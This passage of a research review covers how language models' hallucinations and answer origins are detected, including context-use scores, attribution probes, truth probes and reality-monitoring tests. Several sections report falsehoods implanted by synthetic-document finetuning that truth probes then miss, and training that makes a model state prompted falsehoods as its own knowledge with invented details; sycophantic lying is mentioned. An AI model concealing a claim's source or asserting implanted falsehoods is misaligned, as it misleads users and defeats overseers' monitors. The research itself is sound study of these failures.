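In Llama-2-7B, 1,006 of the 1,024 attention heads had higher context scores on truthful responses than on hallucinated ones. On RAGTruth, a collection of responses that people labelled for hallucinations, the better of two versions of ReDeEP reached AUROCs of 0.75, 0.82 and 0.75 for three Llama models, beating the best rival method by 0.02 to 0.04. Sun and colleagues also disturbed the relevant heads and amplified the relevant feed-forward layers. These changes made truthful responses harder for the model to predict than the same changes did elsewhere in the network, which is some evidence that those heads and layers help to produce such responses.

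Sun and colleagues considered only documents that are accurate and relevant. An answer taken correctly from such a document is also true, so ReDeEP can look like a detector of falsehoods. Suppose a perfect detector of document use is run on 500 answers copied from documents and 500 that a model made up, of which 50 are right by luck. If all the documents are accurate, its AUROC for truth is about 0.95. If half of the copied answers are false because their documents are wrong, the AUROC falls to about 0.74.

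Sun and colleagues also use the score to correct a model while it writes. When $H$ is high, their method strengthens the selected attention heads and weakens the selected feed-forward layers. This should make the answer more truthful if the document is accurate. But if the model was about to reject a false document and answer from memory, the same correction would push it towards the document's false claim.

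Later detectors keep the basic comparison but measure it differently. *SEReDeEP* (2025) adds a measure of uncertainty about meaning. *LUMINA* (2025) measures how late in the network the model's prediction settles on its final word, and treats late settling as a sign that the model is relying on stored knowledge. It associates hallucinations with low use of the context and high use of stored knowledge, so it too will probably not flag a falsehood copied from a document.

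In *InterpDetect*, Tan, Huang and colleagues (2025) calculate scores like ReDeEP's with a very small model, Qwen3-0.6b, and report that the resulting classifiers also work on answers written by GPT-4.1-mini. This is useful because outsiders can't inspect GPT-4.1-mini's activations. But the small model's activations can't have caused an answer that a different model wrote. The classifier must be responding to something about the document and the answer, such as how naturally one leads to the other. That may be good evidence of the answer's origin, but it doesn't directly measure the process that produced the answer.

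*The Attribution Blind Spot* (2026) acknowledges a similar gap. Its method compares a model's internal states when a document was in the training data and when it was not. A difference shows that familiar documents affect the model differently on average, but not whether a particular answer came from memory, since the model can still take its answer from the text of a document it has seen before. The paper says that showing this would require examples in which the experimenter has forced the model to use one source.

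### Forcing the model to use one source

Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026), in *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, built such examples from Wikipedia passages. They first asked a model about a name in three ways without showing it the passage. If the model produced the name at least once, they removed every mention of it from the passage, so that the model had to recall it. Otherwise they left the name in, so that the model had to read it. They trained probes to distinguish recall from reading. The expected answers were true in both cases, so a probe couldn't succeed just by detecting truth.

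The best probes reached a macro-F1 (performance averaged over the two classes, where 1 is perfect) of 0.95 to 0.96 in three models. Classifiers given only the text reached 0.65 to 0.68, so wording explains some, but not most, of the result.

The probes were then tested on prompts in which a false statement contradicted something the model knew. The false answer was in the prompt and the true one was in memory, so the model's answer showed which source it had used. A probe that used the first token of the answer scored 0.77 to 0.81, against 0.64 to 0.76 for an earlier probe that other researchers had trained on such conflicts. The first-token probe had been trained on examples without planted falsehoods, but it could still mostly identify where an answer came from when every answer taken from the prompt was false.

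In the training examples, the passage contained the answer whenever the model had to read it, so a probe could have learned to detect whether the answer was present instead of whether the model used it. Brink and colleagues tested this by giving a model questions that it could answer from memory, together with unrelated passages that happened to contain the answer. The simpler probe's score fell to 0.72, and a more complex probe's score fell to 0.54, close to guessing. The simpler probe had therefore learned to detect more than whether the answer was present, but having the answer in the passage still caused errors fairly often.

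The table shows what each method should return, if it works as designed, when a document wrongly gives Zhu's birthplace as Cairo.

| Method | The model copies "Cairo" | The model recalls "Shanghai" from training |
|---|---|---|
| ReDeEP | Low hallucination score | High hallucination score |
| Brink and colleagues' probe | From the document | From memory |
| FaithEval's rule for false contexts | Correct | Incorrect |
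| A label for truth | Incorrect | Correct |

Only the probe's output is purely about origin. A high hallucination score implies that something is wrong with the answer, while the label "from memory" does not. Brink and colleagues found that models made more errors when they used the wrong source, by up to about 70% when they followed an irrelevant passage instead of memory. But many answers from the right source were also wrong.

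### What the model retains about its source

The models that answered "Tokyo" also reported that the answer came from the document, and Afendulev and colleagues investigated how the models produced that report. While a model processes text, it stores intermediate results for each token in a *cache* and uses them as it continues. After the model answered, the researchers deleted the stored results for the document or replaced them with those for an irrelevant one, then asked the model where its answer had come from. None of the four models changed its report in any run that met the entry requirements, even though the models could quote the replacement document when asked.

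So the models weren't simply checking the answer against the document. In another experiment, Afendulev and colleagues paired runs in which a model had answered "Paris", one with a document that supported the answer and one without. They copied the stored results for the question and answer from one run into the other. The model's report followed the copied results every time, although the words and the document stayed the same. In the two smaller models, shifting these stored results in a fixed direction also made a model that had just copied "Tokyo" report that the answer came from its own knowledge.

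Shifting the results in the same way *while* the model was answering affected the answer. Although told to use the document, the two models switched from the document's answer to the remembered one in 71% and 51% of cases. This links the record to the choice of source, but doesn't show whether the record indicates that a relevant document was available or that the model used it. Both are usually true when the document is false, since a model that answers "Tokyo" is unlikely to have got that answer elsewhere. But if the document is true and the model already knew the answer, it could have answered without using the document.

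A model can also lose track of its source while still depending on it. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, researchers put a false fact in a special tag at the start of the prompt, for example that New York City is the capital of Canada and lies in the Himalayas. They then asked for something that depends on the fact, such as an itinerary for Canada's capital. When the original model, Qwen3-8B, used such a fact, it almost always mentioned that the prompt had supplied it. The researchers then trained the model on documents that treated thousands of other false facts as true, each preceded by its own tag. On simple questions about new facts, the share of answers that used the fact without mentioning the prompt rose from 9% to 86%.

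The trained model still depended on the prompt. The researchers chose training settings that made it assert the falsehood when the tag was present, but no more often than the original model when the tag was absent. But after training, it presented the falsehood as its own knowledge, sometimes with invented supporting details.

Training also changed the model's internal states. The researchers used a method that translates activations into words and counted how often words such as "false" and "wrong" appeared. In the original model, a false fact in the tag produced many more of these words than an empty prompt did. In the trained model, it produced about as few as a true fact. A detector based on these words would therefore flag the falsehood in the original model but not in the trained one, although it came from the prompt in both.

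### Falsehoods implanted by training

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, deliberately put falsehoods into a model's weights, so they knew which training texts the falsehoods came from. One falsehood was that bakers bake cakes at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. For each falsehood, a language model wrote about 40,000 articles, textbook passages and other documents that treated it as true. The researchers mixed these with the same number of ordinary web pages and trained Llama 3.3 70B on them. They compared this method, *synthetic document finetuning*, with putting the falsehood in the prompt and with directly editing selected weights.

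Across 24 falsehoods, direct editing mostly failed to produce a coherent belief. Prompting worked well until someone challenged the model. When asked to answer from first principles, for example, a prompted model often returned to the truth. Finetuned models generally stuck to the falsehoods. They used the wrong oven temperature when writing code for a smart oven, and they maintained most of their falsehoods through a four-turn debate with another model. In a separate test with a model built for long reasoning, more time to think also made little difference.

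Finetuning worked least well for falsehoods that contradicted basic knowledge. A model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law to solve physics problems, but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it.

Slocum and colleagues then trained a standard truth probe on true and false answers to general knowledge questions and tested it on the implanted claims. For most topics, it classified the implanted falsehood as true and the real fact as false, whether the falsehood came from finetuning or a prompt. The exceptions were again the most blatant falsehoods. The result for prompted falsehoods seems to conflict with the November 2026 finding that the original Qwen model registered a prompted falsehood as false. But Slocum and colleagues used a much larger model, the most convincing of 20 prompts, and a different way of reading the activations.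 Whether a model "internally" treats a prompted claim as false may depend a lot on such choices.

A stricter test separated truth from origin better. The researchers implanted 20 false facts and 20 true ones in a smaller model and added 20 topics they had not trained it on. They trained probes on 59 of the 60 topics and tested them on the one left out. Because some implanted facts were true, a probe couldn't do well just by recognising material from the synthetic documents. The probes caught most of the falsehoods, but missed all of those about events after the model's original training data ended and three of the five about plausible earlier events.

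When Slocum and colleagues left out the implanted true facts, the probes caught more of the falsehoods about earlier events. Everything that came from the synthetic documents was now false, so the probes could use any trace those documents had left. The labels still marked truth, but the probes were probably responding in part to training origin. One trace may have been style, since the synthetic documents used words expressing surprise much more often than ordinary web pages did.

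The models didn't seem to use their ability to judge whether the documents were reliable. Slocum and colleagues put a warning at the top of every training document, stating that it was synthetic and meant to make models believe something false. A version of the warning even identified the false claims. Models could recognise such documents as untrustworthy when asked, but training on them still implanted the more plausible falsehoods about as well as before, and only the most blatant ones less well. Similarly, people in the "lost in the mall" experiments remember an imagined scene but forget that they imagined it. Another form of the warning did work. When the researchers trained the model on conversations in which it was instructed to *pretend* that the claim was true, it didn't carry the claim over into ordinary conversations.

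### Misconceptions that people wrote down

Models learn most falsehoods from text that people have already published, so nobody has to implant them. For example, a model may have read many times that humans use only a tenth of their brains. If it repeats this claim, it has probably learned it correctly from its sources. This is harder to confirm for a particular answer than in the cake experiment, where researchers could compare the same model with and without the false documents. They can't easily retrain a large model after removing every page that repeats a popular myth.

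Bang and colleagues hold that an answer isn't a hallucination if *any* part of the training data supports it, even if other parts contradict it. This rule correctly distinguishes a widely copied myth from a birthplace that a model made up. But a large collection of web pages contains some support for many false claims, so the rule would also excuse a claim that a model invented if it happened to appear on an obscure page.

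Their own tests are stricter than the rule. One uses short questions based on Wikipedia, which they assume is in the training data of most advanced models. A model that gave a wrong answer it had learned from a forum would presumably fail, because the test checks the answer against Wikipedia. Another, which is a much better test of origin, uses questions about things that don't exist, such as an invented bookshop. No training text describes the bookshop, so a model that describes it has almost certainly made the description up.

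Bang and colleagues classify TruthfulQA, a benchmark about common misconceptions, as a test of factuality, and object that people often mistake it for a test of hallucination. They also found that some of its reference answers are wrong and that it has become part of models' training data. A model could therefore have learned a false answer from the benchmark, which would then score that answer as true.

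### The reader's mistake and the source's

A model that repeats a false document is more like a person looking at a stopped clock than a person seeing an illusion. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, the visual system makes the mistake. The person looking at the clock sees correctly that the hands point to ten past four, and a perceptual monitor that rejected this perception would be making a mistake. Their error is to conclude that it *is* ten past four. Similarly, a model that copies "Cairo" has read the document correctly, but the document is wrong about Zhu.

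A learned falsehood is more like something a person heard at school and still believes. The person isn't perceiving anything when they repeat it, so a monitor for immediate origin should mark it as internal. A monitor for training origin should pass it, because it came from a teacher and the person has remembered it correctly. If the teacher had said something else, the person would now believe that instead. The two monitors agree about the false document as long as it is still in the prompt and the model is using it.

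Passing faithful falsehoods makes the most sense when the user wants to know what a source contains. A historian who asks for a summary of wartime propaganda needs its false claims reported accurately, so a detector that flagged them would be unhelpful. Bang and colleagues accept that when a source contradicts a well-known fact, developers have to decide whether faithfulness to the source or factual accuracy matters more for their application. Attributing the claim to the source removes part of the conflict. If a document wrongly says that Zhu was born in Cairo, the sentence "According to the document, Zhu was born in Cairo" is still true as well as faithful.

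Most people who ask a chatbot a question want to know about the world. A correct verdict about an answer's origin can harm them if they take it as a sign that the answer is true. Brink and colleagues mention a case in which Air Canada's chatbot misinformed a customer about refunds for bereavement fares, and the airline was held liable. They argue that knowing the source of the answer would have let the airline check it against its policy. Suppose, however, that the airline's web page had contained the same mistake and the chatbot had copied it. A detector that checks whether an answer came from a document would have passed this one, and the customer would still have been misled. The verdict would still have helped the airline by showing that the page needed correcting, not the chatbot.

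## What truth probes read inside a language model

The airline's customer needed to know whether the chatbot's answer was true. A *truth probe* is a probe that tries to detect this. To build one, researchers collect statements that they have labelled true or false, such as "Hydrogen has an atomic number of 1" and "Hydrogen has an atomic number of 34". They run each statement through the model and record the activations at one token, usually the last, in one layer. (A model has a few dozen layers, each of which works on the output of the one before.) Then they train a classifier to predict the labels. The simplest kind subtracts the average activations for false statements from the average for true ones,

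$$w = \bar{h}_{\text{true}} - \bar{h}_{\text{false}},$$

and scores a new statement by how far its activations $h$ extend in that direction, $w \cdot h$. Finally, they test the classifier on statements that it did not meet in training. Researchers often build a probe for every layer and keep the best one. They should choose it on a separate set of statements, because choosing it on the test set would inflate the score.

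In 2023, Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained a small nonlinear neural network to classify sentences as true or false from a language model's hidden states. The sentences covered six topics, including cities, animals and chemical elements. They trained the classifier on five topics and tested it on the sixth, so that it could not succeed by learning facts about the test topic. Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment in *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* and got nearly the same results. They give the original accuracy at the best layer as 71% for OPT-6.7b and 83% for Llama 2-7b. Prompting a model to label the sentences itself gave an accuracy of only about 54%.

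Azaria and Mitchell made their false sentences by swapping in random values, so many were absurd, such as "The zebra uses flying for locomotion". A probe could do well on such sentences by detecting how unlikely they are. Servedio and colleagues therefore made harder ones, using wrong values to which the model assigned about the same probability as the right ones. The original probes' accuracy at the best layer fell to 74% for Llama 2 and 65% for OPT, so unlikelihood explains some but not all of their earlier success.

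Other tests show more directly how a probe can learn the wrong feature. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compares published truth probes with classifiers given only a statement's wording. After training on statements that one number is larger or smaller than another, probes in two models scored 0.97 on translations from Spanish to English, where the wording-only classifiers scored 0.49. But after training only on "larger than" and testing on "smaller than", the probe in the smaller model scored 0.07. It was nearly always wrong, as would be expected if it had learned whether the first number was bigger rather than whether the statement was true.

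Negation has a similar effect. According to *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), probes trained on simple facts were almost perfect on them from the fourth layer onwards. But when "not" was added to the same facts, the probes had an AUROC of about 0 from the fourth to the tenth layer, meaning they ranked false statements above true ones. This would make sense if the early layers encode that "Paris" goes with "France", which is still the case in "Paris is not the capital of France". In the middle layers, the probes handled negation well.

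### Answers that models write themselves

A hallucination detector has to work on a model's own answers, and truth probes do worse on these. Azaria and Mitchell also tested their classifier on 245 sentences that OPT-6.7b wrote. The classifier was right about 56% to 64% of the time, depending on the layer, and at best 71% after they adjusted the threshold.

Servedio and colleagues had models answer trivia questions ten times each and kept the questions that a model got right about half the time. Probes trained and tested on these answers averaged only about 56% to 59%, probably in part because of how the questions were chosen. A probe that detects only that a question is hard, or that the model knows little about its subject, can do well on an ordinary test because hard questions get most of the wrong answers. Detecting this doesn't help when each question has about as many right answers as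 wrong ones.

*Knowing Without Naming* (2026) suggests that much of what truth probes detect is the difficulty of the question. Probes on a model's activations predicted its failures with an AUROC of 0.58 to 0.72. Counting how many of five other models failed on the same question gave 0.86 to 0.93, although this count uses no information from inside the first model. The probe is still useful when only one model is available, but its success is poor evidence that the model detects its own errors.

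Difficulty is only part of the explanation. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) compares right and wrong answers to the same question, which holds difficulty constant. Activations from early in the model's reasoning still separated the right answers from the wrong ones, but across different questions they added little to what difficulty already predicted.

### Associated and unassociated hallucinations

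Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, propose that activations mainly show whether a model is recalling something it has stored, and not whether its answer is true. Suppose a model knows nothing about someone called Brenda Johnston. Asked where she was born, it might make up "Portland". By contrast, it has met the name Barack Obama many times, often near the word "Chicago". It might therefore answer "Chicago" when asked where Obama studied, which the paper treats as correct, and also when asked where he was born, which is wrong. (Obama in fact taught in Chicago and studied elsewhere, but the example still shows how one association can answer two questions.)

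The experiment used 12,293 prompts about people's fathers, mothers, spouses and birth dates, with reference answers from the database Wikidata. Llama-3-8B answered 3,506 correctly. Cheang and colleagues then sorted the wrong answers by how much they depended on the person's name. They blocked attention from the name, so that later tokens could not take in information from it, and compared the model's probabilities for the next token before ($P$) and after ($Q$). Their measure was the Jensen–Shannon divergence,

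$$\mathrm{JS}(P,Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_v P(v)\log\frac{P(v)}{M(v)} + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_v Q(v)\log\frac{Q(v)}{M(v)}, \qquad M = \tfrac{1}{2}(P+Q),$$

which is zero if blocking changes nothing and grows as the two sets of probabilities move apart. For the cut-off, they took the average divergence of the correct answers. The 1,406 wrong answers above it are *associated hallucinations*, and the other 7,381 are *unassociated hallucinations*.

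Associated hallucinations looked much like correct answers inside the model. Part of this similarity follows from the sorting, as the paper acknowledges, because both groups depend on attention to the name. But Cheang and colleagues also disturbed the activations at the name and at the last token, which they had not used for sorting. This strongly affected correct answers and associated hallucinations, and affected unassociated hallucinations less. Correct answers and associated hallucinations were also more common for well-known people. Among the people with the fewest Wikipedia views, 94% of answers were unassociated hallucinations. Among those with the most views, 52% were correct, 14% were associated hallucinations and 34% were unassociated ones.

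The researchers then trained separate detectors to tell correct answers from each kind of hallucination. The table gives their AUROCs for Llama-3-8B.

| What the detector uses | Correct against associated | Correct against unassociated |
|---|---|---|
| Activations at the person's name | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| Attention to the person's name | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| Activations at the last token | 0.69 | 0.93 |
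| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Popularity of the person | 0.48 | 0.87 |

A test that mixed the two kinds would mostly hide the problem. In this data, 16% of the hallucinations were associated, so a detector with the last-token scores on both kinds would have an overall AUROC of

$$0.16 \times 0.69 + 0.84 \times 0.93 \approx 0.89.$$

Cheang and colleagues also trained Llama-3-8B to refuse questions it would get wrong and still answer those it would get right. After training on unassociated hallucinations, it refused 82% of new questions of that kind. After separate training on associated hallucinations, it refused only 33% of new questions that led to them. The model trained on unassociated hallucinations also refused 28% of the questions that led to associated hallucinations and 29.5% of those it had answered correctly. If its refusals had depended on whether its answers would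 be true, it should have refused far fewer of the questions it had answered correctly.

This is good evidence that these detectors respond more to recall than to truth, but the table doesn't show that activations contain no information about truth. The scores near 0.5 come from the answer's probability and the person's popularity. The best probe reached 0.69, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.66 to 0.72, well above chance. Some of that margin above chance could come from differences other than truth, for example if one group contained more birth dates. The paper itself claims that activations "primarily" reflect recall.

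### Recall, truth and origin

Besides truth, reliability and causal origin, a detector might track recall. A model recalls, in this sense, when its answer comes from something it has stored about the subject of the question.

Blocking attention to a person's name tests only indirectly whether a model is recalling facts about that person. Suppose a model's training data never mentioned James Frida Zhu, but the model guesses from his surname that he was born in Shanghai. Blocking attention to the name removes the basis for that guess, so the model's probabilities may change a lot even though it wasn't recalling anything about Zhu. Cheang and colleagues reduced this problem by leaving out attributes that are easy to guess from a name, such as citizenship, but a father's surname is still often guessable.

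Lewis's light meter would pass this kind of test because its landscape disappears in the dark. Blocking a name shows that the answer changes when the name is missing. But a test for dependence would replace the name and check whether the answer changes to match the new person.

Recall also differs from causal origin in the world. The association between Obama and Chicago could come entirely from true texts about where he lived and worked. If a model then answers that he was born there, it has drawn on stored material, but the false claim itself may have appeared in none of its training texts. A model that repeats a wrong birth date from a web page in its training data got the error from a source. Both answers would probably count as associated hallucinations, so a monitor for recall would pass both, while a monitor for training origin should pass only the birth date.

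### Correct answers that are lucky guesses

Cheang and colleagues sorted only the wrong answers by their dependence on the name. They put all the correct ones in a single group, which they describe as facts that the model has reliably stored. But the cut-off was that group's average divergence, so some correct answers must fall below it unless all had the same divergence. Some of those answers may have been lucky guesses, and all of them would have counted as unassociated hallucinations if they had been wrong.

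Lucky guesses would help separate truth from recall, because the answer is true but the model isn't recalling it. A probe that tracks truth should group them with recalled facts, while one that tracks recall should group them with made-up errors. A good place to look for lucky guesses would be the 29.5% of correctly answered questions that the tuned model refused. If those answers had unusually low divergences, the refusals would be wrong if judged by truth but right if judged by recall.

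This data may contain few lucky guesses, however, because a person's spouse or birth date is hard to guess. Researchers choose such questions to keep lucky guesses out. *Inside-Out* classifies 24 kinds of question by whether their answers are hard to guess, and keeps only hard ones. A study of lucky guesses would need questions with easily guessed answers, such as those about occupations or countries, which a model can often get right by giving a common answer.

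A cleaner experiment could use invented people, as Zucchet and colleagues did. Researchers would assign each person one of ten equally common birthplaces at random, then train a model on biographies of only half of them. If the model guessed the birthplaces of 5,000 people it had never read about, about 500 guesses would be right. Some of the biographies would state a wrong birthplace, so that the model would also recall some falsehoods. The researchers would train a probe in the usual way, mostly on recalled facts and wrong guesses, and then test it on the other combinations. A perfect detector of either property would produce these AUROCs:

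| Comparison | Detector of truth | Detector of recall |
|---|---|---|
| Recalled facts against wrong guesses | 1 | 1 |
| Recalled facts against lucky guesses | 0.5 | 1 |
| Lucky guesses against wrong guesses | 1 | 0.5 |
| Recalled facts against recalled falsehoods | 1 | 0.5 |

No probe could achieve a score of 1 for separating lucky guesses from wrong ones, because the model has no information about a birthplace that was drawn at random and that it never read. It is more useful to test whether a probe that scores well on the first row also separates recalled facts from lucky guesses. If it does, its good score for truth came at least partly from recall. The birthplaces need to be equally common because a guess of a common city is more often right, so a probe could otherwise seem to detect lucky guesses by favouring common answers.

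Searches of preprints up to December 2026 found no experiment that isolates lucky guesses and reads the model's activations on them, though several studies come close. *Inside-Out* includes "Unknown and Correct" among four combinations of knowledge and correctness but leaves it out of its probe's training data. The paper also warns that a model's ordinary answers are mostly correct answers to questions it knows and wrong answers to questions it doesn't, so a probe trained on them might learn to detect whether the model knows the answer. *Inside-Out* did not test this, but Cheang and colleagues later found something close to it.

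The labelling instructions in *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations* (2026) go further and count any specific guess as a hallucination, "even if it might accidentally be correct". This label depends more on the answer's origin than on its truth, but it can't be used to compare lucky guesses with unlucky ones.

Lucky guesses can be very common. For *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025), researchers took true-or-false questions that models had declined to answer and asked them again without the option "unknown". If a model knows a share $\alpha$ of the answers and flips a coin for the rest, its accuracy is

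$$P(\text{correct}) = \alpha + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-\alpha), \qquad \text{so} \qquad \alpha = 2P(\text{correct}) - 1.$$

Overall, this gave a known share of about 32%. On the same assumptions, another 34% of the answers were lucky guesses, which made up more than half of the correct answers. The formula estimates the number of lucky guesses but can't identify which answers they were.

*Why Didn't It Check?* (Bronder, 2026) identified individual answers that a model's evidence didn't support, including ones that happened to be right. Qwen3-32B saw a small table with one value missing and had to say which candidate, if any, was the only one to qualify. It could look up the missing value, and its instructions told it not to guess. Each visible table had two hidden versions, and the same answer was right in one and wrong in the other. In 64 cases, the model gave 21 unsupported answers, of which 10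 were wrong and 11 were right by luck. A rule that checked only whether the visible evidence settled the question caught all 21. When the rule then supplied the missing value, the model corrected the 10 wrong answers and kept the 11 lucky ones.

Bronder studied only what the model wrote, but the design also shows a limit of probes. The model receives the same text in both hidden versions, so if it also gives the same answer, its activations are identical. Any probe must then give both answers the same score, even though one is true and the other false. Bronder's rule avoided this problem because it tested for support rather than truth.

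### Two pathways to a probe's verdict

Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Two Pathways to Truthfulness*, come closer to the missing comparison because they sorted both right and wrong answers, but they did so by what the probe's prediction depended on, not by what the answer depended on. They trained probes on the answers of 12 models to four sets of questions. Then they blocked attention from the key words of each question, such as "South Carolina" and "capital", and checked whether the probe's prediction changed. They called the prediction *question-anchored* if it changed and *answer-anchored* if it didn't.

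They checked this division in two other ways. Replacing the subject of a question with the subject of another changed the probe's prediction much more often in question-anchored cases than in answer-anchored ones. Removing the question, so that the model processed only its own answer, had little effect on predictions in answer-anchored cases. These tests matter because the blocking test defined the two groups, so a difference between them on that test alone would prove little.

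Question-anchored verdicts were more common for well-known subjects, and the models answered those questions more accurately. Answer-anchored verdicts were more common for obscure subjects. This pattern fits Cheang and colleagues' results, since a model is more likely to have something stored about a well-known subject. It also suggests that many lucky guesses would receive answer-anchored verdicts, along with many errors and perhaps some recalled facts. Luo and colleagues didn't separate these three cases.

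An answer-anchored verdict ignores the question, so it may have little to do with whether the answer is true. "Columbia" is the right answer for the capital of South Carolina and the wrong one for the capital of Ohio, but the verdict would be the same for both. It could still be a sign of reliability if certain kinds of answer are usually right. A longer answer may repeat enough of the question to be checked by itself.

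Distinguishing the pathways can improve detection. A separate classifier could predict from a model's activations which pathway a verdict would follow, with an AUROC between 0.75 and 0.93 in the three models with tabulated results. Luo and colleagues used its predictions to strengthen or weaken attention from the answer to the question during detection. For Llama-3-8B, this raised the detector's AUROC from 0.70 to 0.79 on one set of questions and from 0.89 to 0.94 on another. The labels were still for correctness, so the improvement doesn't show that the detector became better at tracking truth as opposed to recall.

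### The case for a truth signal

Some recent work supports the idea that probes read a more general signal than recall of a subject. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports that linear probes transfer well between most kinds of truth, including definitions, logic and ethics. They fail on sycophantic lying, where a model tells users what they want to hear, but a probe trained on all the kinds together handles this too. In *Social Priors* (2026), a single direction from one model separated 200 new true and false statements with an AUROC of 0.94 or more in each of 15 models. At a threshold that accepted 1% of the false statements, it typically accepted only half of the true ones. Both studies show that models represent something close to truth when they process statements, but the statements tested don't include a model's lucky guesses.

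*Inside-Out* offers stronger evidence about answers. It trained a probe only on questions whose answers the model probably knew, with one correct and one wrong answer to each. When ranking many possible answers to new questions, the probe placed correct answers above wrong ones more often than the model's own probabilities did, with an average relative improvement of 40% across three models. For 9% of the questions, it ranked the correct answer first even though the model never produced that answer in 1,000 attempts.

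All the answers to a question have the same subject, so this probe can't be detecting only whether the model has stored something about that subject. It might be detecting whether the model has stored that particular fact, in which case it would be detecting training origin. When the training texts are right, a probe for truth and a probe for training origin would give the same results. To tell them apart, researchers need falsehoods that the model learned from its training texts. Slocum and colleagues implanted such falsehoods, and their truth probe mostly classified them as true.

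Bhandari, M R and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, tried to remove misleading clues from the training labels. They added the word "True" or "False" after each of a model's answers, and trained the probe to detect whether that word was appropriate. Let $c$ be 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if not. The label is then

$$z = \begin{cases} c & \text{if the added word is "True"} \\ 1-c & \text{if the added word is "False".}\end{cases}$$

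Every answer appears with both words, or in equal numbers with each, so neither the answer nor the added word alone predicts $z$. The probes were trained on one set of trivia questions and reached AUROCs of 0.68 to 0.74 on a second set and 0.57 to 0.68 on a third. In five of six comparisons, they transferred better than probes trained with ordinary labels. The two kinds of probe also read different tokens, so the labels may not explain all the difference.

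Even with the balancing, a probe can exploit features that correlate with correctness, such as answer length. Suppose 80% of short answers are correct and 80% of long ones are wrong. Length alone doesn't predict $z$, but a probe can combine it with the added word by accepting "True" after short answers and "False" after long ones. This probe would be right 80% of the time without detecting truth. A probe could use recall in the same way. Bhandari and colleagues' non-linear probes are well suited to learning such combinations. Their better transfer suggests they relied less on quirks of one question set, but recall would presumably transfer well too. Testing these probes on associated hallucinations would be more informative.

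Perhaps the probes detect what the model *judges* to be true. A model that has wrongly linked Obama's birth to Chicago might judge "Chicago" to be correct, and a probe for judgement would then make the same mistake as a probe for recall. Negated statements can distinguish judgement from association, because a model may strongly associate Paris with France and still judge "Paris is not the capital of France" to be false. Middle-layer probes succeed on such statements, which suggests that they detect judgement rather than association alone.

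In *Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace*, Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked models whether a proposed answer was correct. A linear probe reached an AUROC of 0.741 just before the question and 0.812 just after it, which suggests that the model made part of its judgement only when asked. When they asked instead whether the answer was *incorrect*, the AUROC of a probe trained on the ordinary question fell from 0.815 to 0.650. It recovered to 0.802 when they removed from the probe the activation directions that changed with the form of the instruction. Pushing the activations along the probe's original direction made the model more likely to call an answer correct, so the model seems to use this information.

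Jang and colleagues' probe worked about as well when the proposed answer came from another model, with an AUROC within 0.009 of that of a probe trained on the other model's answers. The probe therefore can't depend on whether the model being probed recalled the answer while writing it, though that model may still need to recall what it knows to judge the answer. A signal that works equally well on both models' answers could help detect errors, but it doesn't indicate which model produced an answer.

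## Asking a language model which words were its own

A more direct way to test for origin is to ask a model which words it produced. The experimenter knows where each word came from and can score the reply on origin alone. If the test uses single words, the items are neither true nor false, because they make no claims about the world.

### Supplied and invented words

Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard (2026), in *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models*, adapted a standard test of human reality monitoring. They took pairs of related words from lists that psychologists use to study false memories. For half of the pairs, a model received both words and had to copy the second. For the other half, it received only the first word and had to make up the second. It then judged whether the second word had been given or was its own, and rated its confidence from 1 to 6. The six publicly downloadable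 models were four versions of Google's Gemma 3 and two of Meta's Llama models.

The tests used three arrangements of conversation memory. In the first, the model received every request in a single message. In the second, it went through the same steps for one pair over a series of messages. In the third, it worked through a block of 10 or 20 pairs before being asked about any sources.

Without the delay, the models correctly identified every word they had made up as their own. Ranjan and colleagues attribute this to the word still being in view. A model that always claimed the word as its own would also get a perfect score on made-up words, and the models did tend to give that answer. In the version with a series of messages, accuracy on supplied words ranged from 48% for the smallest Gemma to 100% for Llama 3.3.

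Some errors on supplied words occurred because the model had failed to copy the word correctly. If the user supplies "bed" and the model writes "pillow", then calls the word its own, the scoring counts this as a mistake, although the model did come up with "pillow". When everything came in a single message, the smallest Gemma failed to reproduce 63% of the supplied words but correctly attributed all the ones it did reproduce.

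After the delay, the models did much worse, especially on their own words:

| After the delay | Supplied words attributed correctly | Self-generated words attributed correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Overall | 66% | 48% |
| Without feedback | 76% | 38% |
| With feedback | 57% | 57% |

People tend to make the same mistake in tests of this kind, taking words they imagined for words they saw. But a model that called every word supplied would score 100% and 0%, so a gap between the columns may show only a preference for one answer. Psychologists separate preference from sensitivity with

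$$d' = \Phi^{-1}(H) - \Phi^{-1}(F),$$

where $H$ is the share of self-generated words that the model calls its own, $F$ is the share of supplied words that it calls its own, and $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve. Guessing gives 0, whatever the preference. Without feedback, most of the models were close to 0. Llama 3.3 was the exception, with 2.01 for the shorter blocks and 1.62 for the longer ones. One version of Gemma got every self-generated word wrong in 376 of 400 conversations.

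With feedback, the model learned after each answer whether it had been right. This closed the gap between the two kinds of word but hardly changed average accuracy (57.4% without feedback, 56.6% with it). So across the six models, feedback mostly changed which answer they preferred. But the smallest Gemma's $d'$ fell to −0.95 for the shorter blocks, which means it could partly tell the two kinds of word apart but gave its answers the wrong way round. Feedback also made the models worse at copying supplied words.

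Confidence did not indicate whether a judgement was correct. After the delay, average confidence in correct and incorrect judgements differed by 0.001 points on the six-point scale. Correct judgements got slightly more confidence without feedback (0.06 points) and slightly less with it. With feedback, Llama 3.3 became more accurate on the shorter blocks, with a $d'$ of 2.28, but it tended to be more confident when it was wrong. Its confidence ranked correct judgements above wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.34, where chance is 0.5.

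### Is reading a transcript monitoring?

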